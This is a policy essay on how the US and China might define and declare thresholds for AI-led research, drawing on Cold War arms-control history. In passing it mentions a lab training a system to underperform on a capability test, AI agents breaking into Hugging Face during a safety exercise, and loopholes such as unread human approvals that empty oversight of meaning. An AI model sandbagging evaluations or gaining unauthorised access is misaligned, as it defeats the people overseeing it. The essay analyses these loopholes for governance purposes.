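If the US president declares the threshold publicly, laboratory directors in China will know it by the next morning. Beijing may want to keep people in charge of AI research anyway, but it would have to do so without seeming to obey an American order. It could issue its own safety regulation and deny any connection. If a laboratory crosses the threshold, the president's opponents can quote his statement against him. How much this hurts him probably depends on whether voters cared about Chinese AI research before he spoke, so audience costs add less credibility to his threat than the theory suggests.

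If the warning is private, China's leaders can give the same order to their laboratories without outsiders knowing why. But they also know that the president can drop the matter without political damage, so they will look for other evidence that he means it, such as secret intelligence he has disclosed or cyber forces he has paid for. Allies may learn of the threshold only after the United States has acted on it, and would then have to take Washington's word that it had given a warning.

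The split version resembles the American approach in 2022. Allies and laboratories get a general idea of the danger, and Beijing gets a rule it can follow without publicly backing down. But a laboratory that has heard only the public statement does not know where the threshold is, so the arrangement depends on Beijing passing on the private warning. American officials would also have to avoid explaining the vague public statement to reporters, which Perry's assistant failed to do over Libya in 1996. If two officials explained it differently, Beijing could choose the reading that suited it.

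For a first warning to China, the split version looks like the best of the three, mainly because a state could then revise the precise text as the technology changes without publicly backing down. This judgement relies on the evidence about humiliation and private signals, none of which comes from cases involving AI. It also assumes that the Chinese government can control its laboratories.

If China were sending the warning, it could do so privately, but it would have to expect the warning to become public within weeks. The American projects belong to private companies, so a message to the White House would have no effect until somebody told the companies' executives to stay below the threshold. The executives, their lawyers and large investors would want to know why.

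## Unilateral and jointly negotiated definitions

A government that issues a warning unilaterally decides for itself what the terms mean. It could instead negotiate the definitions with the rival it wants to deter. In the 1970s, the United States tried both approaches to defining the word "heavy".

An American–Soviet agreement of May 1972 barred both countries from replacing light intercontinental missiles with heavy ones, but the negotiators could not agree on where to draw the line between them. The American delegation therefore announced unilaterally that it would regard a missile as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet Union had not accepted this definition, and it later deployed the SS-19, which was roughly 50 percent larger than the light missile it replaced. The United States protested but had no agreed definition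 to cite. The SALT II treaty of 1979 contained a joint definition, which used the SS-19 as the upper limit for a light missile.

### Speed, legitimacy, precision and evasion

A state can announce its own definition in a day and amend it the next. The agreed definition of a heavy missile took seven more years. The delay matters more for AI, because a text about research methods could be out of date before two delegations had finished negotiating it.

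A joint definition has more legitimacy than a unilateral one. A rival that has signed it can't easily call it a pretext for sabotage, and other countries can judge a response against it. Those countries may still resent a rule that two powers wrote for everyone. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman welcoming talks with Washington while insisting on a central role for the United Nations.

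Jointly negotiated definitions are not reliably more precise than unilateral ones. Negotiators sometimes settle on a vague word because each side can interpret it in its own way. A government writing alone can choose any numerical threshold, but it may know too little about the rival's laboratories to choose a sensible one.

A rival can evade a unilateral definition by ignoring it, as the Soviet Union did. Once it has signed a joint definition, it has to argue that its conduct fits the wording. Two disputes over missile defence show how much room for argument that leaves.

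### What "develop" meant in the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles, on the theory that a superpower open to retaliation would not strike first. In Article V each side promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The treaty did not define "develop", and the Russian text used a verb closer to "create".

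Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, explained the word to the Senate that July. The ban applied once a prototype or rough working model left the laboratory for field tests. Earlier work remained legal, partly because satellites could not see inside a laboratory. Smith said the Soviet delegation understood the word the same way.

No one challenged this definition until the United States wanted to do something the definition ruled out. In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was to shoot down missiles partly from space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed developing and testing defences based on new physical principles, such as lasers.

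Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that Article V covered only the technologies of 1972, because the treaty described a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. He read a separate agreed statement on future technologies as restricting only their deployment. Smith and the delegation's lawyer, John Rhinelander, rejected this reading, as did Moscow. They took "currently" to mean that the list was illustrative and that the ban also covered later technologies.

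Secretary of State George Shultz said within days that the new reading was justified but that the United States would keep to the old one. The issue contributed to the failure of the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to confine work on space-based defences to the laboratory for ten years, Reagan refused, and an agreement on deep cuts in nuclear weapons collapsed.

Congress did more than the Soviet Union to preserve the old reading. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating and ratification records, concluded in 1987 that the administration was wrong, and helped cut off money for tests that only the new reading would permit. The Clinton administration formally returned to the old reading in 1993. The treaty's forum for such disputes, the Standing Consultative Commission, could decide nothing unless both governments agreed. Smith's public explanation in 1972 was more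 useful because American legislators could hold their own government to it.

Both countries also looked for loopholes in the treaty's wording. The treaty banned air-based "components". The Pentagon planned to fly an infrared sensor on a Boeing 767, so it called the sensor an "adjunct" and argued that it could not replace a radar. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edges, facing outwards. Moscow claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which was exempt, and did not admit the violation until 1989. A company could do the same with AI research by renaming part of its system or claiming a permitted purpose.

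Smith's definition would be hard to adapt to AI. It worked because a missile defence has to leave the laboratory before anyone can rely on it. AI research can go from an idea to a finished model inside one set of buildings, so a rule that began at field testing would leave nearly all of it unrestricted.

### The 1997 demarcation agreements

The ABM Treaty also forbade giving other weapons the ability to counter "strategic" ballistic missiles, but did not specify which missiles were strategic. This became a problem after the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States wanted better defences against shorter-range missiles like Iraq's Scuds. Russia feared that such defences could also stop its nuclear missiles.

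Talks on a dividing line began in late 1993. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on the main figures at Helsinki in March 1997, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the agreements on 26 September that year.

They divided interceptors by speed. A country could deploy a land-, sea- or air-based interceptor that flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second, provided it never tested the interceptor against a target that flew faster than 5 kilometres per second or had a range above 3,500 kilometres. The two target limits are roughly equivalent, since a missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres reaches about 5 kilometres per second. An intercontinental missile reaches about 7 kilometres per second.

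The same limits on targets applied to interceptors faster than 3 kilometres per second, but staying within them did not guarantee that a system was legal. Each country would judge whether its own systems were legal. The agreements banned space-based interceptors and required the parties to notify one another of certain tests and exchange data each year.

The limits applied to tests because radars can track a test, while an interceptor's true ability is a matter of opinion. As a result, an interceptor could stay within the limits in every test and still have some ability against a strategic missile. The negotiators also reached their fullest agreement on the slower interceptors, which were less disputed, and left the faster ones, which worried Russia more, to national judgement.

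The agreements followed four years of work on a definition but never came into force. Clinton did not submit them to the Senate, where leading Republicans opposed the ABM Treaty itself. The dispute also contributed to the failure of START II, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons. Russia's parliament approved START II in 2000 but made it conditional on American ratification of the 1997 package. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left the following June. Russia declared the next day that START II no longer bound it.

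The safe harbour for slower interceptors, a zone in which a country knew it was complying, is still worth borrowing. A similar zone in an AI threshold would assure laboratories that work within it was compliant, even if the two governments went on arguing about the cases above it.

### What Washington and Beijing have said together

The United States and China have not attempted anything as detailed for AI. Their most specific shared statement came on 16 November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already promised unilaterally, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out such a decision. The joint statement covers only the decision itself, so an AI system used to warn a president of incoming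 missiles would fall under the American promise but arguably not under the shared one.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, President Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI. A second summit in Washington that September produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) puts the two governments' sentences side by side, and they nearly match. The White House described a Super Intelligence Dialogue as "established", with its next exchange to occur "by November 2026". China's State Council reported agreement "on the establishment of" an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026". The different names raise separate problems, but both governments gave the dialogue the same tasks.

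Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the US-China AI dialogue under the two countries' existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. They held a first session during their September talks, China's commerce ministry said. The Washington summit nonetheless ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the arrangements as confidence-building measures because they don't restrain either country's AI work and have no means of verification or enforcement.

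Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a regional summit in Shenzhen. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, notes that nobody announced what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

Bessent was more specific about military AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two slightly different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A ship's computer that chose by itself which radio frequency to jam would break the first rule but probably not the second. Neither version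 defines "involved", so an officer who only switched a system on in the morning could count as involved in everything it did that day.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese Foreign Ministry reported Trump's call for cooperation but described no specific mechanism.

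| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Signed AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same principle | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | Super Intelligence Dialogue; channel for incidents | AI Dialogue; channel for incidents; AI must stay under human control | None |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails"; humans involved in military decisions | Coordination on safety; AI must stay under human control | None found |

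The leaders therefore exchanged views on AI in November. It is less clear whether Bessent and He held the promised session of the dialogue. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, but searches up to 4 December 2026 found no joint text and no announcement from either government that a session had taken place. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Chinese officials would have had only Trump's remark to indicate what the United States considered a guardrail.

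### Why an incident threshold is different

The incident channel also needs a threshold, since neither government wants a call about every minor AI malfunction. The channel was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and the two sides were still relying on direct contact between senior officials.

Analysts who spoke to VOA suggested several triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

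Suppose an agent from a Chinese laboratory shut down an American hospital. An incident threshold would require Beijing to telephone Washington, while a deterrence threshold would lead Washington to retaliate. If calling led to retaliation, Beijing would have a strong reason not to call, so the two thresholds must be separate. They also cover different events. A laboratory could automate all of its research without causing an incident, and a fairly primitive agent could cause a serious one.

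The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement for nuclear accidents in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. The agreement contained no threat, but it gave both governments shared terms for describing an event that neither had ordered.

An AI channel could do the same for terms that a deterrence threshold also needs. A report on a runaway agent would have to state who authorised it, how long it ran without supervision, and whether anyone could have stopped it. After a few dozen reports, officials in both countries would have actual cases to show what "without human direction" means. Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents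 to share.

The channel might also fail when most needed. Chinese officials refused to take American calls on the existing military hotline during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. The scholar Carla Freeman, cited in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, thinks that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has chosen a response, which may take days.

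### Graded levels, shared terms or a number

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, wants China and the United States to build a common vocabulary for AI risks before they attempt rules. 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* summarises his proposal, which came days after the September summit, from a South China Morning Post report. Liu argues that AI changes too fast for anyone to fix a clear line between safe and dangerous. He suggests adjusting the level of response as the risk rises or falls, instead of setting an abstract red line.

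The vocabulary would have to define how much autonomy is dangerous, which model behaviours count as security incidents, and when growing risk means a developer should slow down or stop training. Liu says that neither country would need to share core technology or model parameters, or copy the other's industrial policy.

Graded levels are a good answer to salami tactics because a state with five levels can answer a small step with a small measure, instead of having to choose between a large response and none. But each level begins at a threshold, which governments would dispute as they would a single line. Liu's question about when to stop training is itself about a threshold. His method divides the problem into several smaller decisions, where a mistake matters less.

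Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University take nearly the opposite approach. Their proposals, published in September 2026, would rule out a few specific acts. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Both belong to an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

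These red lines are easier to define than Liu's levels because each concerns an identifiable act against an identifiable target. They limit only how states use AI, so a country could build a superintelligent system without crossing any of them.

Jiang's other suggestion, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", would also help with development. It is meant to stop the two countries from using the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen suggest that this is a real danger.

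An earlier set of essays from the same dialogue shows that even deciding what to define first is hard. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson compares three ways of ranking possible AI crises. Governments could multiply each crisis's probability by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability. They could count the scenarios in which a type of system might cause a crisis, but they can't foresee them all. Or they could start with the systems closest to military use, which requires guessing how fast technology will develop. She thinks no method is clearly better, but that governments shouldn't put off talks because of this.

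MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty with numerical limits on training runs, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run performs. The treaty would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The bottom tier is a safe harbour like the one for slow interceptors in 1997, though for a different reason.

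The treaty's ceiling is low enough to forbid anyone to train DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B again. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they chose a cautious figure because setting it too high could be disastrous.

They also expect the figure to become outdated. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result every year (an assumption made here for illustration), after two years a legal training run at 10^24 FLOP would match one that previously took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount used for R1. They would let an executive council led by the United States and China revise the limits. A separate ban would cover research that advances towards superintelligence, with interviews and whistleblowers to help detect violations. This ban has to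 be defined in words rather than by a number, and it has the same problem as Liu's levels and Jiang's human control.

### Drafting a ban on "fully automated AI research"

Hendrycks and Khoja defend the full automation of AI research as a usable threshold. A first draft of an agreement based on it might read, "Neither country will permit fully automated AI research." Negotiators would then look for cases where this wording fails, starting with these.

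Suppose a laboratory's AI systems propose, run and interpret every experiment, and a person clicks "approve" each time without reading anything. On paper, the research isn't fully automated, because a human makes every decision. Sun Chenghao, another member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, warns that in many military systems nominally under human control, the human's role has shrunk to formal approval.

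Negotiators could require that reviewers have enough time to examine each experiment the systems propose. If the systems propose 10,000 experiments a day, 20 reviewers working eight hours each have 9,600 minutes in total, or less than a minute per experiment. But the laboratory could meet the requirement without improving review by bundling a hundred experiments into one request, or by hiring more people who approve requests without reading them. A better test would be to insert deliberately flawed proposals into the queue, as airport managers do with images of weapons on baggage scanners, and count how many the reviewers stop. This test requires access to the laboratory, which a rival could get through a treaty but not from a unilateral declaration.

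A project could be divided so that one company's AI systems design a new model, a second company's systems run the experiments, and a third company trains it. People at each company would sign the contracts, and no company would automate more than a third of the work. To cover this case, the rule has to apply to the whole chain of research that leads to a new model, and each government has to answer for every company under its jurisdiction. The companies could still move part of the work to another country. The ABM Treaty dealt with a similar gap by banning the transfer of restricted systems to other states.

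Under the wider rule, a broad enough chain would include most of the industry, because companies already build on one another's published work and buy one another's AI tools. The draft needs a way to tell a joint project from an ordinary market, perhaps by asking whether the companies share results with one another before anyone else can see them.

A laboratory could improve its AI without ever starting a large training run. Its AI systems might write better software tools for an existing model, find ways to give it more computing time per question, and discover a more efficient training method through thousands of tiny experiments. MIRI's limits on training runs would not cover any of this, though its separate ban on research might. The drafters could instead base the definition on whether the result is better at AI research than its predecessor, regardless of computing power. They would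 then need to agree on a test of that ability, and a laboratory could train its system to do badly on it.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The phrase might mean that the model generates its own training data while people decide what it should learn, which the draft should allow, or that the model decides for itself how to improve. An American official who had only the phrase could not tell which was meant.

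With these repairs, the draft might read:

> Neither country will permit AI systems under its jurisdiction to choose, carry out and apply the research that makes a successor better at AI research, unless people who understand the work choose its direction and can stop it. Approving the work without examining it does not meet this condition. The rule applies whether the systems are in one organisation or in several working together, and however little computing power the research uses.

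| Hard case | Under the first draft | Under the revised draft | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread approval | Allowed | Banned | How to prove that a reviewer understood |
| Divided project | Probably allowed | Banned if the companies work together | When a market becomes a joint project |
| Small improvement | Unclear | Banned if no person directs it | Which test shows improvement |
| "Self-training" model | Unclear | Depends on who chooses the direction | What the company is really doing |

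The revised draft has fewer loopholes but requires more judgement. Lawyers could dispute the meaning of "understand", "direction" and "working together", and satellite images couldn't settle those disputes. If Washington announced this text alone, it would decide every doubtful case itself, and a Chinese laboratory would learn the answer only afterwards. If the two countries agreed on the text, they could attach a list of decided cases and let either side ask for a ruling before a project began. As the ABM Treaty's commission shows, a body that needs both governments' consent can't settle a case on which they are determined to disagree. It could still settle cases that neither government cares much about, and most of a laboratory's questions would probably be of that kind.

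### Secrets and delay

Negotiating at this level of detail could give secrets away. Colin Kahl, an American member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, warns that the openness needed to build confidence in an AI agreement may create real or perceived vulnerabilities and fears of espionage. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their own treaty. Questions can also reveal information. If American negotiators kept asking about unread approvals, their Chinese counterparts might conclude that American laboratories had the problem, or that American spies had found it in Chinese ones.

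The Cold War talks suggest that governments can define weapons without describing their own. In the first strategic arms talks, the Soviet delegation supplied almost no figures on Soviet weapons, and the two sides worked from American estimates. A Soviet general reportedly asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet delegation's civilians. AI negotiators could likewise argue about invented laboratories, as in the exercise above, rather than real ones. Inspections would be harder to arrange without exposing secrets, but negotiators can agree on a definition before arranging them.

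Some Americans see the exposure as a reason to talk. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials argue the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can also read this argument, and may respond by sending delegates who know very little.

A rival could also use the talks to stall, discussing definitions for years while its laboratories approached the threshold. The demarcation talks took four years, which would be a very long time in AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. If China hoped to catch up, it might welcome any delay that slowed the United States more than itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States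 paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

That estimate is an argument against pausing alone, but talks do not require a pause. The September arrangements left both countries free to carry on as before. Delay would be more dangerous for a state that withheld its warning until the definition was ready, because the project it wanted to deter might be finished first.

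Such a state could start by declaring a rough threshold of its own, with an expiry date, and offer to replace it with an agreed one. The American definition of a heavy missile was a similar stopgap. It failed, but it came with no threat and no expiry date. An interim AI threshold would need both. Like a first warning, it would be easier to replace if the state had sent it privately.

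## How a declared threshold binds the state that declares it

An AI threshold written with a rival's laboratories in mind usually describes the declaring state's own laboratories too. If Washington told Beijing that AI research without human direction was dangerous enough to justify sabotage, Beijing would ask what American companies were doing, and so would allies, journalists and Congress. The threshold therefore constrains the declaring state's own conduct, an effect called self-binding.

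Self-binding limits what the declaring state itself can do, so it can burden a leader even if the rival never comes near the threshold. It differs from an audience cost, which a leader incurs when the rival crosses the threshold and he fails to act. Obama's warning to Syria damaged his reputation when he didn't strike, but it hardly constrained American conduct, because the United States had no plans to use nerve gas and was already destroying its stocks. An AI threshold would constrain the United States more, since American companies do much of the research it would restrict.

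### How the words come back to their author

When a state declares a threshold for action, its rivals can claim the same right to act. If the United States threatened to act against automated AI research in China, China could make the same threat against the United States. In April 2003, weeks after the United States invaded Iraq and called it pre-emption, India's foreign minister, Yashwant Sinha, argued that India had a better case for pre-emptive action against Pakistan. China might sabotage an American project without any such precedent, but the precedent would weaken Washington's case when it asked other governments to condemn the attack.

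A rival could easily turn the argument for MAIM against the state that declares the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja describe their red line as something that happens "in a rival state", but they also report that most frontier AI companies are planning for it. The two executives they quote, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, both run American companies. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even allies would have good reason to fear a loss of control.

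Other states, including allies, and domestic critics can demand that a state observe the threshold it sets for its rivals. Most experts believe that Israel has nuclear weapons, and Egypt and other Arab states have long used meetings of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members to demand that it give them up. An ally that Washington asked to support an attack on a Chinese data centre would probably want to know which American data centres were doing the same work. Senators could ask company executives the same question under oath.

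A threshold can also become a standard for regulation. Legislators who want to limit AI research have to define what they are limiting. If the president had warned China over "AI-led research", they would have a definition that the government had already endorsed, and a company would find it hard to argue that the term was too vague for a statute. There is already demand for such a definition. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical account of the essay, Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

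A government can try to exempt itself from its own threshold, but doing so may weaken its claim that the activity is dangerous. How much it weakens the claim depends on the danger. If the danger is that people lose control of the system, the laboratory's location makes little difference. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors) might increase this risk, and OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach that point safely. A government that allowed the work at home while threatening to stop it abroad would appear not to believe these warnings.

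A state can consistently exempt itself from its own threshold if the danger it fears is the wrong country becoming dominant. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that Senator Ted Cruz put this view bluntly in September 2026, saying that if there are going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". But a Chinese official could say the same with the nationalities reversed, and neither statement gives the other side a reason to hold back.

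### What American laboratories report

The most detailed public figures on AI-led research come from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted in September 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

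Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* dates the starting figure of 1% to March. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic found no area where Claude worked fully autonomously. The company calculated these figures from its own records, including Slack messages, and describes the index as a prototype.

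OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses different terms. OpenAI claimed that by September it had an automated "research intern". This is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set priorities and judged results, and they had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary.

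Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up research. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from automation rather than, say, more computing power. Through the summer of 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling.

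That changed in November. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July.

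On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In a document dated the day before, Anthropic stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. So the company had determined that a doubling was coming without claiming that a current model had produced one.

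These figures measure different things. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while METR found that progress had roughly doubled. Both estimates could be right, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data may not reflect how far companies have automated their research, and suggests also tracking measures such as how much research spending goes on capital.

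### Three sample thresholds

Suppose Washington were choosing among three thresholds for Chinese laboratories. It could object to any AI-led research, to research that AI mostly leads, or to research without human direction. The table applies each threshold to the American companies' own figures.

| Threshold | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI-led research | Crossed: 26% in August 2026 | Probably crossed: agents finish some tasks of several hours without intervention |
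| Mostly AI-led research (over 50%) | Not crossed in August; later position unclear | Depends on whether the text counts working time or decisions |
| Research without human direction | Not crossed, on its own account | Not crossed, on its own account |

If Washington had set its threshold at any AI-led research, an American company, Anthropic, would have crossed it before the threshold was even announced. Beijing could then quote Anthropic's own figures in its reply.

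The 50% threshold is not much safer. If Claude's share kept rising by about four percentage points a month, its average from February to August, it would pass 50% in about February 2027. But new technology often spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then quickly. If the share followed such a curve through the February and August figures, it would have passed 50% around October 2026. Two figures aren't enough to tell which projection is better. A government could announce this threshold believing that American companies were below it, then find out from the next company report that they weren't.

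The wording would also have to specify a unit. Agents already did 76% of the work in OpenAI's research organisation by mid-August if work is measured in time, with 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. But people were still in charge if the measure is who chose the direction, because high-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced. If the unit were left open, a Chinese official could choose the first measure and an American official the second.

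Of the three thresholds, research without human direction is the only one that both companies appear to be below. But Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August, and its system for reviewing their past work sent only about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. As in the argument about unread approvals, Beijing could say that reviewing so few cases is not human direction, and Anthropic could answer that people decide what the agents work on and that automated monitors check every action before it happens.

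OpenAI's 2028 target might not cross this threshold either, because the company says its automated researcher will work under human supervision. Anthropic may be closer to crossing it. METR found that people were still in control there, but it also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

On current evidence, an American company would probably cross each of these thresholds before a Chinese one, though this may partly reflect which companies publish figures. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that public knowledge of automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. A Chinese laboratory that published nothing could be further ahead than outsiders knew. A threshold based on published figures would also give American companies a reason to stop publishing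 them.

Anthropic's own threshold would have made a worse red line. If Washington had adopted it in October, an American company would have announced in a stock-market filing in November that it had crossed that threshold.

### The renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without requiring the Soviet Union to do the same. He ordered the Pentagon to plan how to dispose of its stocks and limited research to defence, such as work on vaccines. His advisers doubted the weapons' military value, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Scientists such as Matthew Meselson also argued that biological weapons were cheap enough for much poorer countries to copy, so a strong country gained by discouraging everyone from developing them.

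Nixon's ban on biological weapons bound the United States fairly tightly. He extended it to toxins in February 1970, and the military had destroyed its stocks by 1973. He left out tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam, and this drew criticism. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3 that the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on chemical warfare covered both, with only Australia and Portugal siding with the United States. The dispute helped delay the Senate's approval of the protocol until 1974.

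Other governments made the same commitment, though not all of them kept it. Britain had already proposed a treaty, and the American decision made one much easier to negotiate. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, employing tens of thousands of people. Anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and thought the Americans had merely hidden their work better.

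The convention had no inspectors who could have shown them otherwise. Nixon's own government did not fully carry out his order. In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin.

### The 2022 moratorium on anti-satellite tests

The United States bound itself more narrowly on 18 April 2022, when Vice President Kamala Harris promised that it would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. These missiles fly straight up to hit a satellite instead of first entering orbit. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in such a test, which left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forced the crew of the International Space Station to shelter in their capsules.

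Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea and France made the same promise that year, and more than 30 countries had done so by 2024. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to join them. But of the four countries that had destroyed a satellite with a missile, only the United States made the promise. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained.

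The United States gave up little under the moratorium. It had already finished destructive testing and had not destroyed a satellite since 2008. It kept its missiles and could still test them without hitting anything. China objected that the American proposal banned only a type of test and left countries free to develop, keep and use the weapons.

The promise was much easier to check than Nixon's, because a destroyed satellite leaves debris that other countries' radars can track for years. AI research without human direction would leave no such trace, so an American promise to avoid it would be closer to Nixon's on biological weapons. China could suspect, as Alibek's colleagues did, that the work had continued in secret.

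Unilateral restraint did not in either case change the conduct of the rivals that mattered most. But it helped establish rules that other countries supported, and the Soviet Union had to hide work it might otherwise have done openly.

### Thresholds written only for rivals

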